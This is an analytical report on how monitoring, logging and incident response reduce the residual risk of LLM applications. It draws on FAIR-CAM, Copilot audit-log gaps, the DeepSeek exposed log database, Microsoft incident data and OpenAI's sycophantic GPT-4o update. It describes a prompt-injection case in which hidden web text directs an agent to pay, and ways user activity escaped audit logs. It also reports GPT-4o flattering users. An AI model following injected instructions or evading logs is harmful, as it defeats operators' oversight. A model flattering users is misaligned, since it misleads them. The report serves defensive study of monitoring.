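# How monitoring and incident response change the risk of LLM applications, and what an outside assessor can tell about them

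## Residual risk and how monitoring and response change it

A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model of text that generates text in reply to a prompt. An LLM application is a product or service that combines such a model with prompts, data sources, tools and ordinary software. Its operator is the organisation that runs it, which may or may not have made the model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines such an application as a software system that manages user interactions, business logic and security policies. A fault can therefore begin in other parts of the application as well as in the model.

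A customer-support assistant for an online shop is a simple example. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes sample code for one, an order-management agent with a tool that looks up an order's status and another that starts a refund. An agent here is an application in which the model chooses the next step and the tool to use. When a customer writes that a parcel never came, the software passes the message and the shop's instructions to the model. The model calls the order tool, reads the result, and calls the refund tool if the case seems to fit the shop's rules. The shop may then pay the refund before any employee has read the conversation.

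Such an assistant can pay refunds that the rules forbid, either because the model misapplied the rules or because a customer found wording that got the refund approved. It can show one customer another customer's address. It can also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it retrieves (prompt injection).

### Inherent risk, residual risk and two kinds of control

Inherent risk is the expected loss from an application without any controls. Suppose ten people a year would trick a shop's unprotected assistant into a run of false refunds, and each run would cost the shop $5,000 if nothing stopped it. The inherent risk is then $50,000 a year.

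Preventive controls stop a harmful event from happening. OpenAI recommends screening incoming messages with classifiers, filtering the output for personal data, rating the risk of every tool, and requiring human approval for large refunds until the operator has more confidence in the agent. If these measures stop eight of the ten attempts, two a year still succeed, with a total loss of $10,000.

Residual risk is the expected loss that remains after controls have taken effect. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, gives two common reasons why this risk does not fall to zero. First, controls have their own weaknesses. A filter trained on past attacks, for example, may miss a new one. Second, two capabilities together can create a risk that neither creates alone. For example, details from a tool that reads orders can make a false claim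 to a tool that pays refunds look genuine.

Operational controls address the remaining $10,000 while the application is running. Logging records what the application did, anomaly detection searches those records for harmful or faulty activity, and incident response stops the event and limits the damage. Zhang and colleagues argue that no amount of work on the model will remove every security failure in LLM applications, so operators should treat these failures as expected operating conditions and build monitoring and incident response accordingly. Their position paper does not measure how much loss monitoring would avert. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. It puts logging in a separate "foundational" class because the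 other controls depend on it, which is sensible, since logging does not reduce losses on its own.

A black-box assessor judges an application by using it and reading public documents, without access to its code, logs or staff. The assessor can ask the assistant for an undeserved refund and watch it refuse, which is direct evidence of a preventive control. But the assessor cannot see whether the software recorded the attempt or whether anyone will read the record soon. We need to know how much of the loss depends on monitoring and response before asking what an outsider can infer about them.

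### The chain from evidence to response

The most explicit account of that dependence is the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (January 2025), a standard that extends Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for estimating risk from the frequency and size of losses. The model comes from cybersecurity and has no special provisions for LLMs, but it applies to any kind of loss event. Most control frameworks list the controls an organisation should have, whereas FAIR-CAM describes how each control affects the frequency or size of losses. It also gives each control function a unit and specifies which others it needs to be useful.

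In this model, detection has three parts (visibility, monitoring and recognition), and response also has three. The last column below applies all six to the support assistant.

| Function | What has to happen | Unit | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Evidence of the event exists | Probability that the necessary information is available | The log holds each refund, its amount and the conversation behind it |
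| Monitoring | Someone or something reviews the evidence | Time between reviews | An employee goes through the refunds once a day |
| Recognition | The reviewer can tell harmful activity from normal activity | Probability of telling them apart | The employee sees that forty refunds went to one address |
| Event termination | The operator stops the event | Time from recognition to control | Staff switch off the refund tool |
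| Resilience | Normal service continues or resumes | Time in a degraded mode | Human agents handle refunds meanwhile |
| Loss reduction | The operator recovers or limits part of the loss | Money | The shop reverses some of the payments |

Detection works only if all three of its functions work. If the log is complete but nobody reads it, the shop detects nothing. The same is true if an employee reads it every hour but cannot tell a false claim from a true one. The shop can respond only to events it has detected. The response functions depend less on one another, so a shop that cannot reverse payments still benefits from switching off the refund tool.

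According to the FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM*, prevention reduces how often losses occur, while detection and response reduce their size by shortening the time a harmful event runs. How much that shorter time matters depends on the event's velocity, which FAIR-CAM defines as the time from the start of the event until its full loss has occurred. Hourly review greatly reduces the loss from an event that takes days, but review every few days does very little to reduce the loss from one that takes hours.

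Visibility figures are easy to overstate. In the FAIR Institute's example, a building has four entrances and a camera on one of them, so visibility is 100% at that entrance but 25% for the building. An LLM application also has many points to monitor. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that operators record, besides prompts and answers, which documents the application retrieved, the arguments it passed to its tools, policy decisions, user approvals, the model version and the output of any safety detectors. A shop that keeps only the chat text could see that the assistant promised a refund but not what amount it sent to the payment system. The components often run on different machines, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented logging across such infrastructure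 as a barrier. That report, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Fuller logs also add risk, because they can hold secrets and customers' personal data.

Recognizing an attack is probably the hardest step for LLM applications. Thousands of failed passwords in a minute are plainly an attack, but a refund paid on a false story looks much like one paid on a true story in the log. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that faults in conventional software tend to show explicit symptoms, whereas attacks on LLMs often cause failures that can be recognized only from context.

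*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that scores each step of a model's output and raises an alarm when a score falls below a threshold. The missed-detection risk is the probability that every score stays at or above the threshold even though the sequence is unsafe. Recognition, in FAIR-CAM's sense, is one minus that probability. An operator can set the threshold to hold missed detections at a chosen level, but in the paper's experiments, holding them low led to a correspondingly high rate of false alarms. False alarms add to the cost of running a safeguard and take up the time of people who would otherwise be responding to real events.

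Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe were often unsure what the response plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, outlines a plan in which the operator pauses the agent's tools or lets them run only in simulation, requires human approval, withdraws the agent's short-lived credentials, and preserves the state of the session for investigators. Switching off a refund tool may take a minute, but other repairs take longer because the operator may have to quarantine what the agent has stored in its memory or go back to an earlier model.

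### How much of the loss remains

The FAIR-CAM quantities are enough for a rough calculation of what detection and response save. The formula here is an illustration and not part of the standard. Let

- T be the event speed, with the loss growing evenly from zero to its maximum over that time;
- m be the interval between reviews;
- t be the response time, from recognition to the end of the event;
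- d be the probability that a review catches the event, which is visibility times recognition.

With probability 1 − d the operator misses the event and bears the whole loss. With probability d the operator catches it at the next review. Since the event may begin at any moment between two reviews, the average wait is half an interval, m/2. (The FAIR Institute halves an interval in the same way, taking 45 days as the average life of a fault that an organisation looks for every 90 days.) The response then takes a further t, so that on average the loss stops at a fraction (m/2 + t)/T of its maximum. Putting the two cases together:

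**Expected loss as a share of the maximum = (1 − d) + d · (m/2 + t)/T**

The formula is valid while m + t is at most T. Above that, some events finish before the response does, and the formula would count more than the maximum loss.

For a run of false refunds that lasts 72 hours, with visibility of 0.8 and recognition of 0.7, d is 0.56. With a daily review and a twelve-hour response, the expected share of the loss that remains is 0.44 + 0.56 × 24/72, or about 0.63. For the shop with two $5,000 runs a year, that reduces the residual risk from $10,000 to about $6,300. If the shop instead reviews every hour and responds within an hour, the share falls to 0.44 + 0.56 × 1.5/72, or about 0.45, and the expected yearly loss to about $4,500.

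The second shop works much faster but still loses almost half of what it would lose with no detection. Working even faster would help little, because the share cannot fall below 1 − d, which is 0.44 here. To get below that, the shop has to see more or recognise more. If recognition rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the share would fall to about 0.52 at the slow pace and 0.30 at the fast one.

This floor assumes that an event missed in one review is missed in all later ones. That is reasonable when the reviewer has no way to recognise the trick, because applying the same rules again gives the same result. It is too pessimistic when misses come from bad luck or fatigue. If each hourly review had an independent 0.7 chance of catching an event that left evidence, the shop would catch nearly all such events, and the share would fall to about 0.22, close to the 0.2 of events that leave no evidence. Rerunning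 an automatic rule is closer to the first case, and changing human reviewers may be closer to the second.

Treating the loss as growing evenly is also a simplification. The formula overstates what a given response saves if most of the money goes in the first hours, and understates it if the attacker starts with small test refunds. It also leaves out payments that the shop later reverses.

Monitoring and response help less when an event is fast. Suppose the false refunds take six hours instead of 72, and the shop keeps its daily review and twelve-hour response. It saves nothing, because the response alone takes longer than the event. With a one-hour response, a review helps only if it falls within the first five hours, and the expected loss is still about 95% of the maximum. Monitoring doesn't reduce the loss from an event that ends before anyone looks. For losses that happen within seconds,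 the only useful review is an automatic one that runs before the refund goes out, which in effect makes it a preventive control.

The same improvement in controls can thus reduce risk a lot in one application and little in another. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model. As controls improve, the residual risk of a warehouse robot drops steeply, while that of a banking agent declines more gently. The robot's risk is more sensitive to containment and recovery, and the banking agent has lower hazard rates and less amplification of its losses to begin with. Both scenarios are modelled, so the slopes depend on the parameters the paper assigns.

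### Fewer attempts and fewer repeats

Shortening an event is the most direct way in which monitoring and response lower risk. They can also lower the number of events.

One way monitoring can reduce incidents is by deterring the people who would cause them. The FAIR Institute counts monitoring and policy enforcement among deterrents, reasoning that people who expect consequences are less likely to attempt a harmful act. It measures the effect as a percentage reduction in the probability of such an act. It is doubtful how far this applies to a public chatbot, because the FAIR Institute's overview describes deterrence as generally applicable only to insiders such as employees and contractors, who have a job to lose. A stranger with a disposable email address has less at stake. A ban works more directly, by removing the offender's access. FAIR-CAM classes this as avoidance because it reduces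 contact between the threat and the asset. The ban's value depends on how easily the offender can return under another name.

Monitoring can also reduce risk through repair, because the operator can use records of an event to learn how it happened and then close the gap. *SoK* says the purposes of monitoring include both shortening the time to containment and supplying evidence for hardening later releases.

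Repairing the flaw behind an incident can reduce losses as much as responding faster. Suppose the shop with a daily review and a twelve-hour response has two runs of false refunds a year, both exploiting the same flaw. If it catches the first and repairs the flaw in time, the second never happens. The chance of catching the first is 0.56, so the expected number of runs falls from 2 to 1.44 and the yearly loss from about $6,300 to about $4,500. Moving to hourly reviews and one-hour responses saved the same amount. But repair also depends on detection, because the shop won't know there is a flaw to repair unless it notices the first run or later finds the loss in its accounts.

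### Why the figures do not stay put

Visibility, recognition and the other factors can change over time, although the analysis above treats them as fixed numbers. A supplier's model update can change the form of the assistant's messages, or a developer can rename a log field so that a rule searching for the old name finds nothing. The detector keeps running, and the lack of alerts can be mistaken for a lack of problems. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which estimates the risk that attackers exploit software flaws, lists maintenance cycles, patching delays and new attack techniques as reasons controls become less effective. Its model does not yet include a decay function for control effectiveness, which the paper leaves as a future refinement. Suppliers add to the problem for LLM applications. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was difficult to adapt their monitoring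 to vendors' rapid releases.

FAIR-CAM calls a departure from a control's intended condition a variance, and the FAIR Institute gives a formula for what variances cost:

**Reliability = (1 − VF/365)^VD**

Here VF is the number of times the control fails each year, and VD is the number of days each failure lasts. The result is the share of time the control works as intended. A control that fails once a year for 36 days is about 91% reliable. If someone fixes it within 7 days, its reliability is about 98%.

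Suppose the shop's detector breaks twice a year and recognises nothing while broken, and the shop tests it every 90 days and mends any fault at once. The average failure then lasts 45 days, and reliability is about 78%. This lowers recognition from 0.7 to 0.55 in practice. With a daily review and a twelve-hour response, the expected share of the loss rises from 0.63 to 0.71. The shop has not changed its procedures, and its staff would probably still quote the first figure. An outsider knows even less. The FAIR Institute says the main obstacle to measuring another company's controls is the lack of complete, accurate and timely information about their state over time.

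The reliability formula also treats each control separately. *Control Physiology*, a 2026 paper, tests that simplification with an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many units follow their own rules and affect one another. In 1,000 simulated runs of a ransomware attack on a hospital, the controls' effectiveness differed from the FAIR-CAM formula's prediction by about 17%. The difference came from outside changes that affected several controls at once, and it disappeared when controls only drifted out of order on their own.

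Repair capacity mattered more. Once the time available for repairing controls fell below a threshold of 5 to 10 engineer-hours a month, faults arrived faster than staff could fix them, and the expected loss rose to about 2.8 times its former level. That threshold is specific to the hospital scenario, but a similar backlog could form in any organisation where controls break faster than staff can repair them.

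The simulation also showed that when a control that checks other controls degraded, faults accumulated undetected in everything it was supposed to check. *Control Physiology* attributes this to the structure of FAIR-CAM and expects it to hold beyond the hospital, though the simulation did not include an LLM application. In the shop, the equivalent would be if the quarterly test of the detector stopped working. The 45-day average would no longer apply, and a broken detector could stay broken until a customer complained or the accounts failed to balance.

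## Missing audit records in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it to summarise a report, it finds the file, reads it and writes the summary. Microsoft's service should then record this in the customer's audit log, a list of who did what and when that the customer's security staff can search and export. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, found that Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving any trace of it in the log.

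### The fault and its repair

Korman discovered by accident that the log was unreliable, when he tried to produce some entries to test a product, as he recounts in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He then found that a user could cause the omission on purpose, for any file. He describes the log in those cases as empty, whereas Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. In either case, searching the log for the file would have found nothing.

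He reported the fault to Microsoft on 4 July. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case page still showed that its staff were trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. In a test published on 22 August, Office 365 IT Pros found that the records now named the files.

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had already raised the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* reported his warning that attackers could take data through Copilot without producing logs. The gap was therefore open for at least about a year, though its starting date is not public.

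Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the fault to customers. It also declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier that security staff use to track a known vulnerability. It first said that CVEs are for fixes that require customers to act, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. heise online's *AI assistant* points out that this reason contradicted Microsoft's promise a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services even when customers don't need to act. Microsoft then said that it had rated the fault "important", not "critical". Korman concedes that this second reason is consistent with Microsoft's policy.

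The policy is harder to defend in this case. Microsoft (2024) had quoted, with approval, the CVE programme's recommendation to disclose a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier has to act or assess a risk. Customers did not have to install anything, but a company that had searched its log to decide whether a departing employee took files had a risk to assess, and it could not assess that risk without knowing that the log had been incomplete.

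### What the gap did to risk

The gap did not give anyone access to new files, because the preventive control still limited Copilot to what the signed-in user had permission to open. But the customer lost visibility, which the rest of the FAIR-CAM detection chain depends on.

According to Microsoft's documentation, a complete record should include the name, location and sensitivity label of every file Copilot used, and whether Copilot read, created or modified it. A customer might set an alert for any employee who has Copilot read forty confidential files in an hour. If the entries are missing, the count stays too low to trigger the alert, and the customer sees nothing unusual.

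Missing records can also mislead later investigations, because an investigator who searches the log for a file and finds no access will probably conclude that nobody opened it. Korman was especially concerned about organisations that rely on the log to comply with HIPAA, the American law on health data. The repair did not cover past events, and heise online concludes that some accesses are no longer traceable.

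Nobody has published the share of reads that went unrecorded, and an average would be misleading anyway because some thieves may cause the omission deliberately. Suppose that Copilot omitted 5% of reads by chance, so that visibility was 0.95. With the figures used earlier for the shop (recognition of 0.7, a daily review, a twelve-hour response and an event lasting 72 hours), about 0.56 of the maximum loss would remain. If a third of the people stealing files also knew how to cause the omission, visibility for thefts would fall to about 0.63 and the remaining share of the loss would rise to about 0.70. The log would not reduce the loss from those thieves. A customer could estimate the 5% by testing, but it has no way to measure how many thieves know how to avoid being logged.

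Neither Korman nor heise online reports a theft that used the gap, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because such a theft would have left few traces.

### What an application has to record

The Copilot fault involved a single kind of record. Zhang and colleagues offer a much fuller scheme, which divides the work of an LLM application into eight stages and lists the evidence each kind of attack could leave at each stage. The table applies these stages to the support assistant.

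| Stage | What happens | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user sends a prompt | A customer writes that a parcel never came |
| 2 | The coordinating software asks which tools are available | It finds the order tool and the refund tool |
| 3 | The software sends the model a combined prompt | The model receives the message and the shop's instructions |
| 3* | The model draws on outside documents or memory | It retrieves the refund policy |
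| 4 | The model returns an interim answer and a plan for using tools | It proposes to look up the order |
| 5 | The software runs the tools and collects the results | The order tool returns the delivery status |
| 6 | The software assembles the final prompt | It adds the delivery status to the conversation |
| 7 | The model writes the final response | It drafts a reply about the refund |
| 8 | The software delivers the response | The customer reads the reply |

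Stages 3 to 5 can repeat several times before the application answers. The retrieval step, 3*, is where the missing Copilot entries belong.

Prompt injection through a retrieved document, which the paper includes in its fourteen threat categories, also happens at 3*. In the paper's example, an agent summarises a web page of product reviews. An attacker has hidden text in the page that claims the user has authorised a tip, then instructs the agent to call the payment tool. If the operator logs only the user's prompt and the final answer, the log won't show what caused the payment.

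Several records would help explain suspicious payments. If the operator logs the identity and search rank of each retrieved document, an investigator can see whether the same page came up before every such payment. A hash is a short code computed from a passage's text, and it changes if the text does, so it can show that someone altered the page. The document's source, author and date of last update can reveal a sudden edit to a popular document. The operator can also record where the software placed the passage in the prompt, because models are more likely to follow instructions near the end.

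Only the retrieved text shows the injected instruction directly, and even that can be ambiguous because legitimate manuals also contain many commands. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions may be impossible to distinguish from malicious ones.

For sensitive data leakage, another of the fourteen categories, the most useful record links the user, the query and the document retrieved. This link was missing in Copilot. In one of the paper's examples, a junior developer asks about a project's financial risks and the application retrieves a restricted file about salaries. The answer may look normal to a reader, but comparing the record with the file's access list shows that the developer should not have received it. A run of unusually broad queries can also suggest that someone is trying to extract as many documents as possible.

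Other records show leaks in the final answer, at stages 7 and 8. If a scanner found a home address in the draft and the log shows the software did not redact it, the filter failed. If the draft and the delivered text are almost identical despite the scanner's warning, redaction is weak. A record of which rule decided each case helps to find the cause, such as an update that switched off a working filter.

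### Checking afterwards and checking during operation

An operator can use these records while the application is running or after it has finished. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines a monitor as a program that takes the inputs and outputs so far and reports whether a rule is satisfied, violated or not yet decided. A log auditor reports this verdict for every step of a finished log, so any monitor can also audit by replaying the log from the beginning. But only a check during operation can stop the next step. If the shop requires human approval for refunds above $200, a monitor can hold a $300 refund before it is paid, while an auditor would find it only afterwards.

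Many operators would give either job to another LLM. Alamdari and colleagues tested LLM judges on logs from three simulated settings (truck deliveries, cooking and science experiments) and compared them with a method in which an LLM only labels what happened at each step and a program written in formal logic checks whether the sequence breaks a rule. With small models doing the labelling, this method detected violations better than much larger models that judged the whole log. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably improve them, which suggests that they had trouble following events over time.

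A second experiment supports that explanation. The judges had to decide whether one event eventually followed another, with 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models began to fail at about ten steps, while the most capable ones handled this simple pattern but became less accurate on more complex ones. The large judges in the first experiment included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, so current models may do better. The division of labour still looks sensible for a shop that allows a refund only after the return has arrived, perhaps weeks later.

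The same paper tested monitors that intervene. The monitor sampled possible continuations to estimate the risk that the agent would break a rule within the next three steps. If the risk was too high, the monitor chose the best of five new outputs, reminded the agent of the rule, or took the next output from a version of the model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and setting, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

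Checks during operation take time, however. Zhang and colleagues recommend running lightweight fixed rules first and calling an LLM only for risky or ambiguous cases. Customers of a hosted application may be unable to check events during operation, because they depend on a log that the supplier delivers late. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), which tested a related Microsoft product, allowed 24 hours for all events to reach the customer's log. If a log arrives a day late, even hourly review finds an event about a day after it happened.

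Neither kind of check can make up for missing records. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the labels are complete and accurate when they prove that their method's verdicts are correct. If Copilot reads a confidential file and the log doesn't record it, the monitor or auditor will find no violation of a rule against reading that file.

### Protecting the log

Someone who wants to hide an event can also attack the log. Insiders are well placed to do this, so *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends that the people who run the application not also control the evidence about it. A common technical protection is to store in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Copies on a separate system protect against someone who rebuilds the whole chain.

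Entries can also disappear on the way to the log. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events the application sent with those the analysis system received, since a difference may indicate loss or tampering. They also recommend recording every change to the monitoring settings.

A fault that Datadog Security Labs found in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, shows the reason for that last recommendation. Until Microsoft fixed it, someone with editing rights could remove an agent's login requirement, turn off its conversation logging and publish the new version, all without leaving a record of the changes. An outsider could then have questioned the agent anonymously and extracted its data, also without a record. Datadog describes this as a possible attack and does not report a real one.

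These protections apply only to entries that exist. Hash chains would not have revealed the Copilot gap, because nobody altered an entry. Comparing sent events with received ones would also have missed it if Copilot never sent the file's name. The customer needs evidence of the activity from outside the log to find such an omission.

### When the log is the hazard

A fuller log would help with most of these problems, but it would also give an intruder more to steal. In January 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz examined the public internet addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password (Fortune, 2025). It held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with users' chats and secret access keys in plain text.

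The database also allowed full control over its operations, so an intruder might have been able to read, alter or delete the evidence. Wiz only listed what was there and told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the access. Wiz does not report whether anyone else had found the database first.

People usually answer this objection by proposing to redact the log, keep it for a shorter time or restrict who may read it, but each of these measures makes an investigator's work harder.

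Some data can be redacted with little harm to an investigation. Investigators rarely need a customer's full card number or a working access key, and Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the proportion of sensitive fields that the software masks before storing them. Removing the text of conversations is more serious, because the wording of a prompt may be the only sign of an attack. Microsoft's audit log contains no message text, only identifiers and other details such as a flag for attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* defends this choice on the grounds that administrators could otherwise read employees' conversations, and that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest them. Leaving out the text makes the remaining details more important, and the file name, which was the main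 evidence of what Copilot had read, went missing.

Logging a hash of each retrieved document, rather than the document itself, lets an investigator check whether the document has changed since the application retrieved it. But if the attacker has since deleted the document, the investigator cannot recover the instruction from the hash.

Short retention limits how much an intruder can steal, but also how far back an investigation can go. Microsoft keeps audit records about other companies' AI applications for 180 days. If the same limit applied to a customer's Copilot records, a customer who read Korman's account on 19 August 2025 could have looked back only to 20 February, about six months after Bargury's talk. Some laws set a minimum retention period, so operators may not be free to choose a shorter one.

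If an investigator needs a second person's approval to read conversations, the wait delays the response to an incident, which matters most when events move fast. Zhang and colleagues also recommend logging who reads the logs, to catch an employee who repeatedly looks up the same person.

Keeping audit records also creates a legal risk. Office 365 IT Pros, citing the law firm Redgrave, notes that if records show which files Copilot consulted, an opponent in a lawsuit may demand those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly. A company might want to keep fewer records for that reason, but this would be bad for security, because the same records may be the only way to show that a sensitive file was not involved.

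### Comparing known activity with the exported log

Customers could have found the Copilot gap without Microsoft's help by comparing the log with a list of things they knew Copilot had done. Datadog Security Labs used this method on Copilot Studio in August 2025. Its researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours, searched the log and compared the results with Microsoft's list of events that the log should contain. Four kinds of event were missing: sharing the agent, publishing it, changing its authentication and changing its conversation logging.

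For Copilot, a customer could have created some harmless test files, asked Copilot about them in many different ways and noted the time of each request. A day later, it could have searched the exported log for every file. The number of requests matters. If Copilot omits a share p of reads at random, the probability that n test reads reveal at least one omission is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

With p at 5%, sixty reads have about a 95% chance of exposing the gap. With p at 1%, the customer needs about 300 reads for the same chance. A clean result from sixty reads is therefore good evidence against a frequent random fault, but not against a rare one. It is also weak evidence against omissions that a user can cause deliberately, unless one of the test requests happens to have the same effect. Korman first found the fault by accident, which suggests that a test request could realistically have triggered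 it too.

Test files would show that the gap existed, but not which real files were missing from the audit records. To identify those files, the customer would have needed a second record of the same conversations. Office 365 IT Pros describes two: compliance records in each user's mailbox, from which it was able to decode Copilot's full response, and a programming interface that returns the history of interactions. If a stored response summarised a confidential contract and the audit record for that minute listed no file, the customer would have found a likely omission. This check would have worked only for conversations the customer had kept, and someone would have had to read employees' exchanges with Copilot. It also requires that the fault did not affect the second record. The mailbox records now list the files Copilot consulted, but according to Office 365 IT Pros this appears to be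 a recent change, so during the gap the response text may have been the only clue.

A customer also has to repeat the comparison. In October 2025 Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of Copilot Studio event were being logged. In November two of them, changes to authentication and to conversation logging, were missing again. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in March 2026 it told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog still found that the two events were logged only some of the time.

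## Faults that users noticed before the monitors did

The Copilot log lacked evidence that an investigator would need. But an operator with a complete record of prompts and answers can still fail to notice that the answers have become worse, because nothing in the record marks the bad ones. In FAIR-CAM's terms, this is high visibility with low recognition. Users are often the first to notice because they read the answers.

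### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a database in which Microsoft's engineers record faults in the company's cloud services, with the cause and repair of each. The study covers hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in generative-AI services, such as the one through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. It compares them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services over the same period.

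| | Generative-AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected, rather than monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents that people detected | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors detected | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Mean time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

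"People" includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so customers found fewer than 38.3% of the incidents.

The monitors of the AI services left more incidents for people to find, and more of their alarms were false. Moving an alarm threshold, such as the limit of 4% failed requests in an hour that one of Microsoft's monitors used, reduces one of these errors but increases the other. A badly chosen threshold could therefore explain a high rate of one error, but is unlikely to explain high rates of both. It is more likely that the monitors were measuring the wrong things, or too few.

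Chen and colleagues' explanation supports the same conclusion. Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service, and there was little variety among them. The services were also young, with 45.9% still in development or preview.

Mitigation took about 1.7 times as long in the AI services as in the other services. (The paper also gives a ratio of 1.83, which does not match its averages.) Late or vague reports explain part of the delay. A monitor's report names the failing service and often links to a troubleshooting guide, whereas engineers had to hand 14.3% of human-reported incidents to a different team. But AI incidents took longer to mitigate even when a monitor had found them. One symptom could have several causes. Gibberish in an answer, for example, might come from a worn-out processor, a wrong setting or a bug. Quick improvised fixes resolved 54.7% of incidents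 in the other services but only 22.4% in the AI services.

These figures describe one company, and Microsoft published the times only in normalised form, so outsiders can't tell whether a unit is an hour or a day. The AI services were also newer than the others, so their monitors might have been poor because the services were new rather than because they used AI. The database contains only incidents that were detected. Monitors made 61.7% of those detections, but if some faults went undetected, monitors caught a smaller share of all faults. The data end in February 2024, and both the models and the monitors have changed since.

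Most of these incidents were also not wrong answers. In a smaller sample of severe incidents, the service ran normally but returned bad output in 14.5% of cases. These were mostly low-quality answers, along with content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. The other severe incidents were slow or failing services and failed deployments, which conventional monitors are built to find.

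### Why a wrong answer raises no alarm

A conventional monitor counts events that the software can identify as failures, such as an error code or a reply that takes too long. On 25 July 2026, a configuration update disrupted the service that signs users in to ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) could time the disruption almost to the minute, from 1:59 to 2:50 a.m. and again from 4:24 to 4:58 a.m., because users' requests had produced errors.

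Suppose instead that the shop's support assistant tells customers they have 14 days to return a parcel when the rule is 30. The order tool works and the reply arrives on time in the right format, so the software records a success. A monitor can detect the mistake only if it has the correct answer for comparison. Participants in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues named the lack of such reference answers as a barrier. They also asked how to establish a baseline and how large a deviation from it should trigger a review. In live use, correct answers often arrive late, cost too much to obtain or never become available.

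Software can try to judge answers without a reference answer. Chen and colleagues list three methods: asking the model to judge its own answer, training a second model on answers that people have labelled, and asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. They considered none of these cheap or fully effective. The third can miss errors because a model that has learned the wrong return period will give it consistently.

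Flattery is even harder to detect, because a flattering answer may contain no false statement. Praise for one business plan may be deserved, so the fault appears only across many conversations, when the model praises nearly every plan.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

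A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the tests before release. The automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared a small number of users on the new version with users on the old one, those on the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

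The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, one of which rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied on users' ratings and preferences, so if people like flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test. A larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

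OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It then spent two days watching early use and internal signals, including users' feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation). This quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

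Some of OpenAI's testers noticed the fault before the release, and users noticed it soon after. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions an automatic alarm. The company needed about three days to recognise the fault and about two more to remove it completely. A faster rollback would have shortened this period, but OpenAI would have avoided it entirely by acting on the testers' doubts.

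OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

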